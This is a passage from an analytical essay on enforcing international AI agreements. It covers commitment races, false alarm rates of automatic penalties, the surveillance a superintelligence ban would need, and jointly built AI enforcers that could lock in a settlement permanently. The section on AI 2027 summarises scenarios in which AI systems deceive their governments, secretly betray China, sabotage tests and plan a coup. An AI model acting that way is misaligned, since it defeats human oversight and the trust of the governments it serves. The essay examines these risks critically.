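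Kahn also imagined giving the computer a list of everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do. The United States could write these rules itself, and the only penalty for breaking them would be the end of the world. The computer would enforce them automatically, as it might enforce a treaty, but the Soviet Union would never have agreed to them.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a less drastic way to make a terrible threat believable. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still threaten to create a risk of one, for instance by sending troops into a confrontation it may not be able to control. Schelling also argued that a threat should be no larger than necessary, because it may fail to deter or be carried out by accident. Perimeter fits this advice better than Kahn's machine because it was normally switched off and controlled only the weapons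 the Soviet Union already had.

### The first to bind itself

Kahn's list of forbidden acts shows why a device that can commit someone to a promise can also commit them to a threat. The device only has to carry out an instruction, whether that is "pay if I cheat" or "attack unless you give me what I want".

Suppose two states can divide gains worth 100, but get nothing if they fail to agree. If neither has bound itself, they split the gains equally. But if State A first activates a device that will block any deal giving A less than 99, State B can have only 1 or nothing, so it accepts 1. If B had activated such a device first, B would have got the 99. If each activates a device before seeing what the other has done, their demands add up to 198 and they get nothing.

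Each state therefore has to weigh the chance, p, that the other is binding itself too. Binding itself is the better choice if

99(1 − p) > 50(1 − p) + p,

which holds whenever p is below 98%. So a state that is 97% sure of a collision should still go ahead. In the equilibrium in which both follow the same rule, each binds itself 98% of the time, and they end up with nothing about 96% of the time. If a collision also starts a war that costs each state 20, each binds itself only 70% of the time. They still collide 49% of the time, and each gets an average of 15.7 when it could have had 50.

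Kokotajlo called this kind of contest a commitment race in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races Problem*. He worried that the race could begin before the parties had even met. An AI that predicts its rival will insist on 99 out of 100 does best to accept 1, and a rival that foresees this will insist on 99. Each may therefore want to commit before thinking carefully about the other, since that thinking might persuade it to give way, and it could end up making its most important commitments with little thought.

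*Game Theory on the Blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) showed that a smart contract can commit a player to an action that would be irrational when the time came, and so make an empty threat credible. If only one player has a contract, that player in effect moves first and the others have to respond. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) applies this to an auction of several identical items. Under certain conditions, one bidder can use a contract to get an item free while the other bidders enter a lottery for the rest. The others go along with this because they might also get an item free, and the seller loses most of the revenue.

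*Commitment and credibility* gives a reason to expect promises to benefit more than threats. To prove a complicated commitment, an AI may need the other side to put time and effort into checking it. A trading partner will make that effort, but a target of extortion can refuse to. The essay makes an exception for crude automatic devices, which are easy to understand and suit destructive threats but cannot express the terms of a complex trade. A short public contract may also be an exception, because anyone can read it easily and its target would be reckless to ignore it.

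### Limiting the damage from threats

One proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to both sides' instructions that leaves each at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however those played out. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would otherwise fight over territory tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. If the territory is worth 100, A would win 60% of the time and each side would lose 10 by fighting, then war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, while the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B.

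Neither side gives up its bargaining position, so both should find the change easy to accept. But the weaker side stays weak, and a party that no longer fears war may make more aggressive demands. Programs that renegotiate, like those in the scheduling example, give only limited protection against this. When the possible deals include a 99-to-1 split, these programs guarantee each player a payoff of only 1.

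Another possibility is to control which commitments others can verify. *Commitment and credibility* suggests that a shared system for checking commitments could include a rule against aggression, to prevent its use for extortion. Human law already works like this to some extent, since a kidnapper cannot make an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if the ransom isn't paid. The rule would be harder to apply to treaties, because every penalty for breaking a treaty is also a threat. The system would have to distinguish threats that protect an agreed right from threats that extract a concession, and the states involved might disagree about which was which.

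### How often an automatic penalty would hit an innocent state

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. It had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. If an automatic penalty could not be stopped, it would take effect even if someone recognized that the alarm was false.

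Even a very reliable inspector makes mistakes if it checks often enough. If each check of a compliant state has a chance e of producing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 data centres and an AI checks each one daily, making 365,000 checks a year. Suppose also that real violations occur once every 20 years on average and the AI catches 90% of them. These invented figures show how low the error rate would have to be.

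| False alarms per check | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance in ten years | Share of penalties that hit an innocent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 31% | 97% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.6% | 31% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4% | 3.6% | 8% |

An error rate as low as one in 100 million would be hard to confirm. For 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 300 million realistic checks without a false alarm, as many as the system would make in about 820 years.

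Requiring two sensors to agree helps only if they fail for different reasons. If each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million checks. But if 1% of one sensor's false alarms have a cause that also fools the other, shared false alarms will be about 11 times as common, which means four wrongful penalties a year in this example. Perimeter's conditions were less likely to be falsely met at the same time, since an earthquake might have shaken the ground but would not have produced a flash or radiation.

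A delay before the penalty would give people time to catch mistakes, much as The DAO's 27-day lock did. If reviewers stopped 99% of false alarms, a system with an error rate of one in a million would punish an innocent state about once every 270 years. That might be acceptable for a fine, but it would be too often for a penalty as severe as the war in the earlier example, where one false alarm every 500 years was enough to cancel the treaty's benefit. The reviewers could also let a guilty state off, so the parties would again have to worry about punishments being negotiated away.

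## How much surveillance complete enforcement would need

An automatic penalty can only apply to detected violations, so complete enforcement would require monitoring everywhere a violation could occur. A ban on battleships requires monitoring shipyards, but a ban on something one person could make at home could require monitoring every home.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial and some have been harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or collect all the glass and batteries. Some people would destroy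 cities even if they knew the police would catch them.

According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. The default condition has three features: states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

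Threats of punishment don't stop such people, so the police would have to intercept them before they acted. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would be over 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each tried once to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, the rest would still destroy eight cities. Governments are easier to restrain because they care what happens to them afterwards. In Gan's model, monitoring could deter governments even if most cheating would succeed.

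Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" to show what intensive policing might involve. Everyone would wear one around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would upload encrypted video and sound, and AI would classify what the wearer was doing. If something looked suspicious, an officer would see the feed and could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People could take the tag off only in places with other sensors, which would include most buildings. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. He does not estimate what such a device would cost now.

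As safeguards, Bostrom suggests that software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until an investigation needed them, and that other people and AI systems would watch the officers. In another version, 100 randomly chosen citizens would see an anonymous clip, and the authorities would get the original only if at least ten voted to investigate. Because a new danger might give only hours or days of warning, a government could also build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch on the rest.

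He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he does not claim that the benefits of surveillance on this scale would outweigh its harms. Such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He also doubts that watching citizens would do much for peace between states. It might make arms treaties easier to verify, but governments with more control over their people have historically been able to fight bloodier wars.

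### What a ban on superintelligence would monitor

The freedom tag is a thought experiment, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft agreement. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. All four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and believe that superintelligence built with present methods could plausibly cause human extinction.

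The draft limits training runs, measured in arithmetic operations, and groups of chips, measured against Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Only in a monitored facility |

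Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one, so an owner who stayed under the chip limit could not easily break the ban. But at the same efficiency, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the upper limit in 12 days. The coalition would therefore have to monitor declared clusters and also find fairly small hidden ones.

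Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban also covers research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

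Scher and colleagues think these rules are enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its Article IX would also let inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts.

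Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the centralized chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed only one to ten people. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but the strength of that reason depends on how long the monitoring could stay as limited as they intend.

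### The enforcement breaking point

As AI researchers find more efficient methods, they need less computing power to build a system of a given ability. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) asks when this would make an AI treaty's rules ineffective. It defines a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of computing power below which the policy no longer works.

Inspectors have to stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain feasible for longer than the search for hidden chips, because inspectors can monitor chips individually and only a few companies make the essential parts.

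A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. One program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

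Including smaller data centres also widens the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors looking for the smaller sites by their electricity use would also have to consider millions of ordinary businesses.

Suppose that a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100s to build today, and that the number halves every year. (Both figures are invented.)

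| Years from now | H100s needed | What inspectors would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | A huge data centre, difficult to hide |
| 3 | 12,500 | A data centre that satellites can usually identify |
| 7 | About 780 | A building with ordinary commercial cooling |
| 10 | About 98 | Equipment the size of a shipping container |
| 13 | About 12 | A cluster too small for MIRI's draft to monitor |
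| 17 | Fewer than 1 | A single chip |

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a single chip would be enough after ten to eleven years. They warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

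Tracking every new chip would not catch a cheat who hid 1,000 chips before the agreement began. That would be far too few to matter at the time, but in the example it would be enough after seven years if the chips still worked.

The breaking point of 10,000 H100s could be too high or too low. Koopmanschap and Barten base it on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is deliberately hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their study also excludes consumer chips.

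MIRI's research ban is meant to keep the required number of chips from falling. In effect, the coalition would monitor tens of thousands of researchers so that it would not later have to monitor billions of computers. The ban would become harder to enforce once AI systems could do the research themselves, because anyone with access to a capable system might be able to break it. Inspectors would then have to look at what people asked their AI systems to do, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive than monitoring training.

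### Whether monitoring can stay narrow

Scott Alexander defends the chip rules of AI 2040's Plan A in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares them to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories register with the government and accept inspections, pharmacies have to keep their stock secure, and doctors can look up who has bought the drugs. The system annoys doctors and patients, but it has not led to general surveillance. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move AI chips from about the middle of American industries by regulatory burden to the 95th percentile.

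These rules wouldn't cover phones and laptops at first. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to gather in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, governments might tax them or require chips that can't train AI. Alexander concedes that Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although nobody would search people's computers for old ones.

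This is a good answer to the claim that any regulation of AI chips leads to a police state. It is less reassuring about the later years of an agreement, because the 5% to 10% estimate depends on current training methods. If the computing power needed halved every year, the 5% figure would fall to about 0.005% of today's devices after ten years. Plan A's open research could speed up that decline.

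Another way to limit surveillance is to control what it reveals. Bostrom discusses "structured transparency", under which officials receive only the information they legitimately need. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, a 2020 paper by Andrew Trask and several co-authors, develops the idea. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, shows its handler whether a suitcase contains explosives but reveals nothing about the clothes inside. For more complicated searches, the paper calls for systems that analyse data without exposing it and give answers that can't be used to infer the rest of the data. People also need evidence that the data are genuine and the analysis is correct, as well as rules about who can change the system.

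An AI could in principle do the dog's job with the video from a freedom tag, by deleting everything except evidence of a violation. But it would make mistakes. If it wrongly reported each innocent person once a century on average, officers would see private video of about 220,000 innocent people worldwide every day. The same error rate for 1,000 data centres would produce ten false reports a year.

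### When someone else takes control

A limit on what a system reports may not last if someone else takes control of the system. The limit is most secure if the equipment never collects the sensitive information. A new government that seized the warhead detectors described earlier could not recover a bomb's design from their totals, and it would learn little about its opponents from a data centre's electricity meter.

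A freedom tag, by contrast, would record almost everything and rely on software to hide most of it. The next government could add political meetings to the list of suspicious activities without replacing any devices, and an AI that had reported only bomb-making would then report dissidents just as reliably.

Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's operation. Suppose five bodies must all agree to any change, and each has a 10% chance of coming under a would-be dictator's control within ten years. If those risks were independent, the chance of the dictator controlling all five would be one in 100,000. But a 2% chance of a coup that captured all five together would make the overall risk at least 2%.

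International control has a similar weakness. If the United States and China had to approve every change, neither could secretly redirect the system against the other. But they could agree to let each other use it against their own citizens. The two countries would be the first members of the council governing MIRI's agreement, so the people under surveillance would depend on at least one of them to object.

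Emergency powers could also widen the rules quickly. In the companion treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the head of the new agency could immediately change the limits on computing or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it, which would take only six votes if the minimum of ten members attended. A power like this is probably necessary because a discovery could suddenly make the old limits useless, but it would also let a small group decide which researchers to watch.

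Alexander has a related worry about Plan A. A government less idealistic than its authors might ban open-weight models, which concentrates power, without adopting the plan's requirement to publish research, which spreads power.

### Leaving room for disobedience

Even an honest controller might be enforcing a bad rule. Legal scholars have asked whether governments should enforce ordinary laws perfectly once technology allows it. Christina Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008) considers when to use such technology and when to limit it. Michael Rich's *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) considers inventions such as a car that detects alcohol and won't start for a drunk driver.

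Legislators can't foresee every case, which is one reason to leave some room for disobedience. A drunk man may need to drive his family away from a wildfire. A prosecutor or jury could excuse him afterwards, but that wouldn't help if his car were built not to start for drunk drivers.

Disobedience can also help people change a bad law. In 1998 police in Texas charged two men with having sex in a private home, and their appeal led the US Supreme Court to strike down laws against gay sex in 2003. If Texas had made the act impossible, the men would have had no conviction to appeal. Perfect detection might instead have turned the public against the law sooner by producing many more arrests, or it might have frightened people into obeying.

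A ban on AI research could also contain mistakes, such as forbidding a method that would make AI safer. MIRI's draft lets researchers ask for changes to the boundary of banned research, so they have a legal alternative to breaking the ban. This would work only if officials were willing to admit that the boundary was wrong.

Treaty inspectors also have reason to want some disobedience, because they rely on whistleblowers. An employee who reports a secret AI project to foreign inspectors is probably breaking the law at home. A government with enough surveillance to catch every illegal researcher could also catch anyone who spoke to the inspectors. If each government ran its own system, surveillance meant to enforce the treaty could make governments' own violations harder to discover.

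These arguments are much weaker when the crime is mass murder. Bostrom argues for a power to stop acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and few would want to leave anyone able to release a deadly virus. But equipment that could detect every such act could usually detect many other activities too.

### Where monitoring could stop

An agreement between states can work even if inspectors miss some minor violations. If only a large training run could give a state a decisive advantage, inspectors can ignore home computers and small clusters, watch chip factories and data centres, and search for large hidden sites. This requires intrusive inspection of one industry, but not general surveillance.

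Governments can sometimes arrange an industry so that anyone breaking the rules has to go through a few places. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need their own machine for making it. MIRI's draft similarly lets owners of small clusters move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Neither arrangement would work against a method that needed only equipment people already had at home.

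If a few dozen chips became enough to build a dangerous system, inspectors would need access to ordinary offices and warehouses, or reliable records of everyone who owned AI chips. If a home computer became enough, complete enforcement would mean monitoring home computers or the people who used them. A government could still tolerate some violations if it could deter most offenders and limit the damage from the rest. Plan A's designers hope nobody will need the agreement by the time so little hardware is enough.

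## A jointly built AI enforcer and the risk of permanent entrenchment

Inspectors, treaty-following agents and automatic penalties leave governments with their own forces, so a determined government could still break the agreement. To prevent this, the boldest proposal is for rival states to jointly build an AI system, give it more force than any of them has, and leave it to enforce the agreement.

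### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, includes such a system, called Consensus-1, in both of its endings. American and Chinese superintelligences design it together.

In one ending, the United States never slows its AI development. In 2029, it and China end an arms race by agreeing to replace their AIs with a successor, Consensus-1, that is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Monitors watch as the old models are removed from the chips. But the AIs that designed Consensus-1 built it to serve their own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

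In the other ending, an American company slows down long enough to build Safer-4, which is loyal to the Americans who control it. China's DeepCent-2 is loyal to nobody, and in July 2028 it secretly offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs draft a public peace treaty and a secret bargain, and design Consensus-1 to enforce both. Its first duty is to uphold the terms, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. Factories switch to chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI, and both countries replace their old chips at about the same pace. Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, while Chinese leaders hear only about the public treaty. Around 2030, a coup that the AIs have planned for years overthrows the Chinese government.

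*AI 2027* offers both endings as forecasts, but the group recommends Plan A, a "verified slowdown" as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Trusting it while it is half built

States would have to keep their promises until the enforcer was strong enough to compel them. *AI 2027* suggests that the chips already converted would protect the rest of the process. If a country reneged when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. The converted systems would also be tasked with searching for hidden data centres, so inspectors would not have to find them all.

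This works best between equals. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that force depends only on computing power and that converted chips fight for the treaty. State A has s times as much computing power as State B and has converted a share r of it. If A reneges, it will be the weaker side once

r > (s − 1)/(2s).

If the two states have equal computing power, any conversion is enough. But in the slowdown ending the American company has five times the computing power of its Chinese rival, so the threshold is 40%. Until then China would depend on American goodwill, and converting its own chips would not help. China would therefore want the United States to convert first, but in the scenario they convert at the same pace. Replacing the most important chips first, as *AI 2027* suggests, would shorten the dangerous period.

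The arithmetic also assumes that converted chips serve the treaty. To believe that, each government would have to trust the AI that negotiated for it, the goals the two sides wrote down, the training meant to instil those goals, and the factories that made the chips. The monitors in *AI 2027* confirm only that the new system has replaced the old ones, which happens in both endings. They cannot tell whether it is the system their governments intended to build.

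A warning from the other side might not help. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They do run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans suspect that it sabotaged the tests.

*Freeing Thucydides* expects trust to be less of an obstacle. By the time such a deal is possible, leaders will rely on AI to run their armies and economies, so the advice to accept it will come from systems they already trust. Leaders also need only believe that the deal is better than attacking first or falling hopelessly behind within months. These are plausible reasons for leaders to sign, but they can rely on a system without having checked it. In the race ending, such reliance allows the AIs to deceive both governments.

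### A federation or a new sovereign?

*Freeing Thucydides* uses the American federal government as its precedent. That government consisted of people from the member states, who could refuse to serve it. When eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, many army officers resigned to fight for them, and it took four years of war to bring the states back. An AI enforcer would have no officers who could resign, so it might guard a good treaty more reliably. But it would be much harder to stop if the treaty or the AI turned out to be bad.

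Consensus-1 begins as part of an agreement that both countries have incentives to keep, but it eventually becomes a sovereign. Early in the conversion to the new system, a country could still break the agreement, though the consequences would be severe. Once a supermajority of the chips on both sides run the system, a country that wanted to attack the other would have to win "a tough civil war first", according to *AI 2027*. From then on, the agreement lasts whether or not either government still wants it. A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the group's 2026 follow-up, describes a Consensus-1 that rules the Earth, caps each AI's share of the resources in space, and has robot police to protect property.

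A sovereign of this kind could still avoid interfering in many areas. For example, *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that the parties could let culture keep changing if they valued that. But it concedes that the settlement would serve whoever held power when the deal was made. If the AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could divide everything among themselves and make the division permanent.

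### How it could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

The institution must first preserve its goal. It could store AI minds that had discussed hard cases at length with its founders, then start up a fresh copy whenever a new question arose. Nobody can consult the drafters of an old text this way about a case they never imagined. The institution could also correct errors in its data by comparing copies and going with the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption at a given point, the majority will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time. With nine copies, it will be wrong about one time in 80 million. A fire or an earthquake could damage many copies at once, so the institution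 would keep them in different parts of the world.

Next, AI systems must pursue the goal and keep pursuing it. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this step, because perfect storage does not stop an AI's goals from drifting as it learns about the world. They suggest frequently resetting the systems to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For important decisions, the institution could put the question to several fresh copies, giving each the evidence in a different order. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could keep them away from it, or even halt progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues hope few institutions would do this, but point out that even incoherent values could survive that way.

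The last step is defence. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could build more loyal AIs than there are people, and use them to stop anyone from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution or escaping into space. Natural disasters would threaten it less than they threaten humanity. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilization, which would add up to 63% over a million years if the risk stayed constant. Most of the danger comes from dust blocking the sun and killing crops, which AIs running on nuclear power could survive. Alien civilizations or the exhaustion of usable resources could still end the institution.

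No government has come close to lasting this long. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove the main reasons past governments failed.

| Cause of instability | Example | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AIs would not age, and copies could replace any that were lost |
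| New technology and ways of life | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | A dominant coalition would be too far ahead for an invention to put others in power |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | Loyal AIs would do the soldiers' work |

The argument rests on two large assumptions. The first is that people solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a fairly easy version would be enough, because the AIs would not need to be superhuman and a dominant institution would not have to compete with careless developers. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, people fail to solve alignment. The second assumption is that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. Rivals who had built a joint enforcer and given it their weapons would already have met this condition.

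Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it or that it would be good. Leaving aside the possibility of aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they suggest a probability of at least 20% as a cautious estimate. They also allow that most people might eventually reach similar values, which would make early choices matter less.

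An arrangement could become permanent without anyone choosing that at the start. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a coalition could secure a few decades of stability, then use that time to make the arrangement last for centuries. *Freeing Thucydides* likewise predicts that small agreements will grow into comprehensive ones.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Entrenchment, or lock-in, occurs when nobody inside or outside an institution can change its rules any longer. Error correction that keeps a treaty's terms from changing would also preserve its mistakes. If the parties cannot renegotiate, they cannot forgive a violation, but they also cannot fix a bad rule, such as a ban on a method that would make AI safer.

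Consensus-1 would be much harder to end than an ordinary treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). An AI whose treaty duty overrides all later orders might refuse even a joint request from both governments to end the agreement.

The parties could instead design the enforcer to accept amendments that both approve. Neither could then free itself alone, so this would give little help to a government planning a breakout. But it would correct only mistakes that both want corrected. If the treaty were the lopsided weapons cap under which State A gets 4 and State B gets 1.5, A would veto a return to equal terms. The two governments could also use an amendment to cancel the penalty for a violation. To prevent this, the enforcer could apply amendments only to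 future conduct and only after a delay. Protecting against someone who had deceived both governments would be harder. In the race ending, American officials almost always accept their AI's recommendations, so their consent would be a weak safeguard.

An expiry date would force the parties to reconsider. Finke proposes a five-year limit on the computing power used to train AI. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke assumes that no party can shut down another's AI development, so the proposal does not depend on an irresistible enforcer.

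The parties can easily verify that a date has arrived, but the danger may not have passed by then. Finke warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race. Conditions based on safety progress would track the danger better, but experts might disagree about whether the parties had met them. An absence of AI accidents would be easier to check, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one.

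Expiry would be riskier if an enforcer held the parties' weapons, because it would have to return them, and whichever country could use them sooner would then have an advantage. Both countries would know the date in advance, as in a repeated game with a known last round. An early deadline for renewing the agreement would give warning of a refusal, but it would not stop a state that was pulling ahead from refusing.

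Withdrawal clauses let one party leave without the others' consent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice but no reason. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for every member in 1936. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a withdrawing state to cite extraordinary events. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and many members still do not recognize it. Under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state must give 12 months' notice and cannot leave while it is in an armed conflict.

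Finke would let members withdraw from an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice, mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up with them. Developers have built a frontier data centre in only about four months, so members should be able to leave in that time. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

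The notice period also has to protect the members who stay, which can conflict with letting a member leave in time to respond to an outsider. Suppose members would need six months to rebuild defences they had handed to an enforcer, while an outsider could overtake them in four. Six months' notice would be too slow to deal with the outsider, and anything shorter would leave the remaining members exposed to the one that left. With any withdrawal clause, the enforcer could guarantee peace only until the end of the notice period.

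The parties could also give the enforcer a narrow mandate, such as preventing one state from attacking another, so that it would have fewer rules to get wrong. Finnveden and colleagues note that an AI meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction need not handle every borderline case as its creators would, as long as it stops all the clear violations and rarely interferes with normal life.

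But if the enforcer banned only attacks, a country could still build an AI capable of defeating it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant institution might have to prohibit any AI superior to its own. So even a narrow ban on conquest would probably include a limit on AI research and the surveillance needed to enforce that limit.

### What might be worth entrenching

The argument for making a ban on conquest permanent is that a single successful conquest might be permanent too. If the ban had a 1% chance of being repealed each year, it would have a 63% chance of being repealed within a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 10%. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. They think it could be good for an institution to resist every change except those made through a few approved routes, such as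 voting or moral reflection. Germany's constitution does something similar by barring amendments to its principles of human dignity and democracy.

On the other hand, people may entrench something terrible because they badly want peace. In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a war by reassuring the slave states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. An irresistible enforcer guaranteeing the 1861 amendment might have prevented the war and preserved slavery indefinitely.

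Even a ban on conquest could sometimes do great harm. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. An enforcer that stopped every invasion would have kept the Khmer Rouge in power. The United States and China would also have to specify which borders the enforcer should defend, and they would have to settle the status of Taiwan first.

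These objections apply less to making only the procedure for changing the rules permanent. The countries could permanently bar either one from altering the enforcer alone and require changes to take effect slowly, while leaving everything else open to amendment. Someone would still have to judge whether both countries had freely consented to a change. If the enforcer did this, a fault in it could prevent that same fault from being corrected. If people did it instead, anyone able to deceive or intimidate enough of them could get the ban on conquest lifted.
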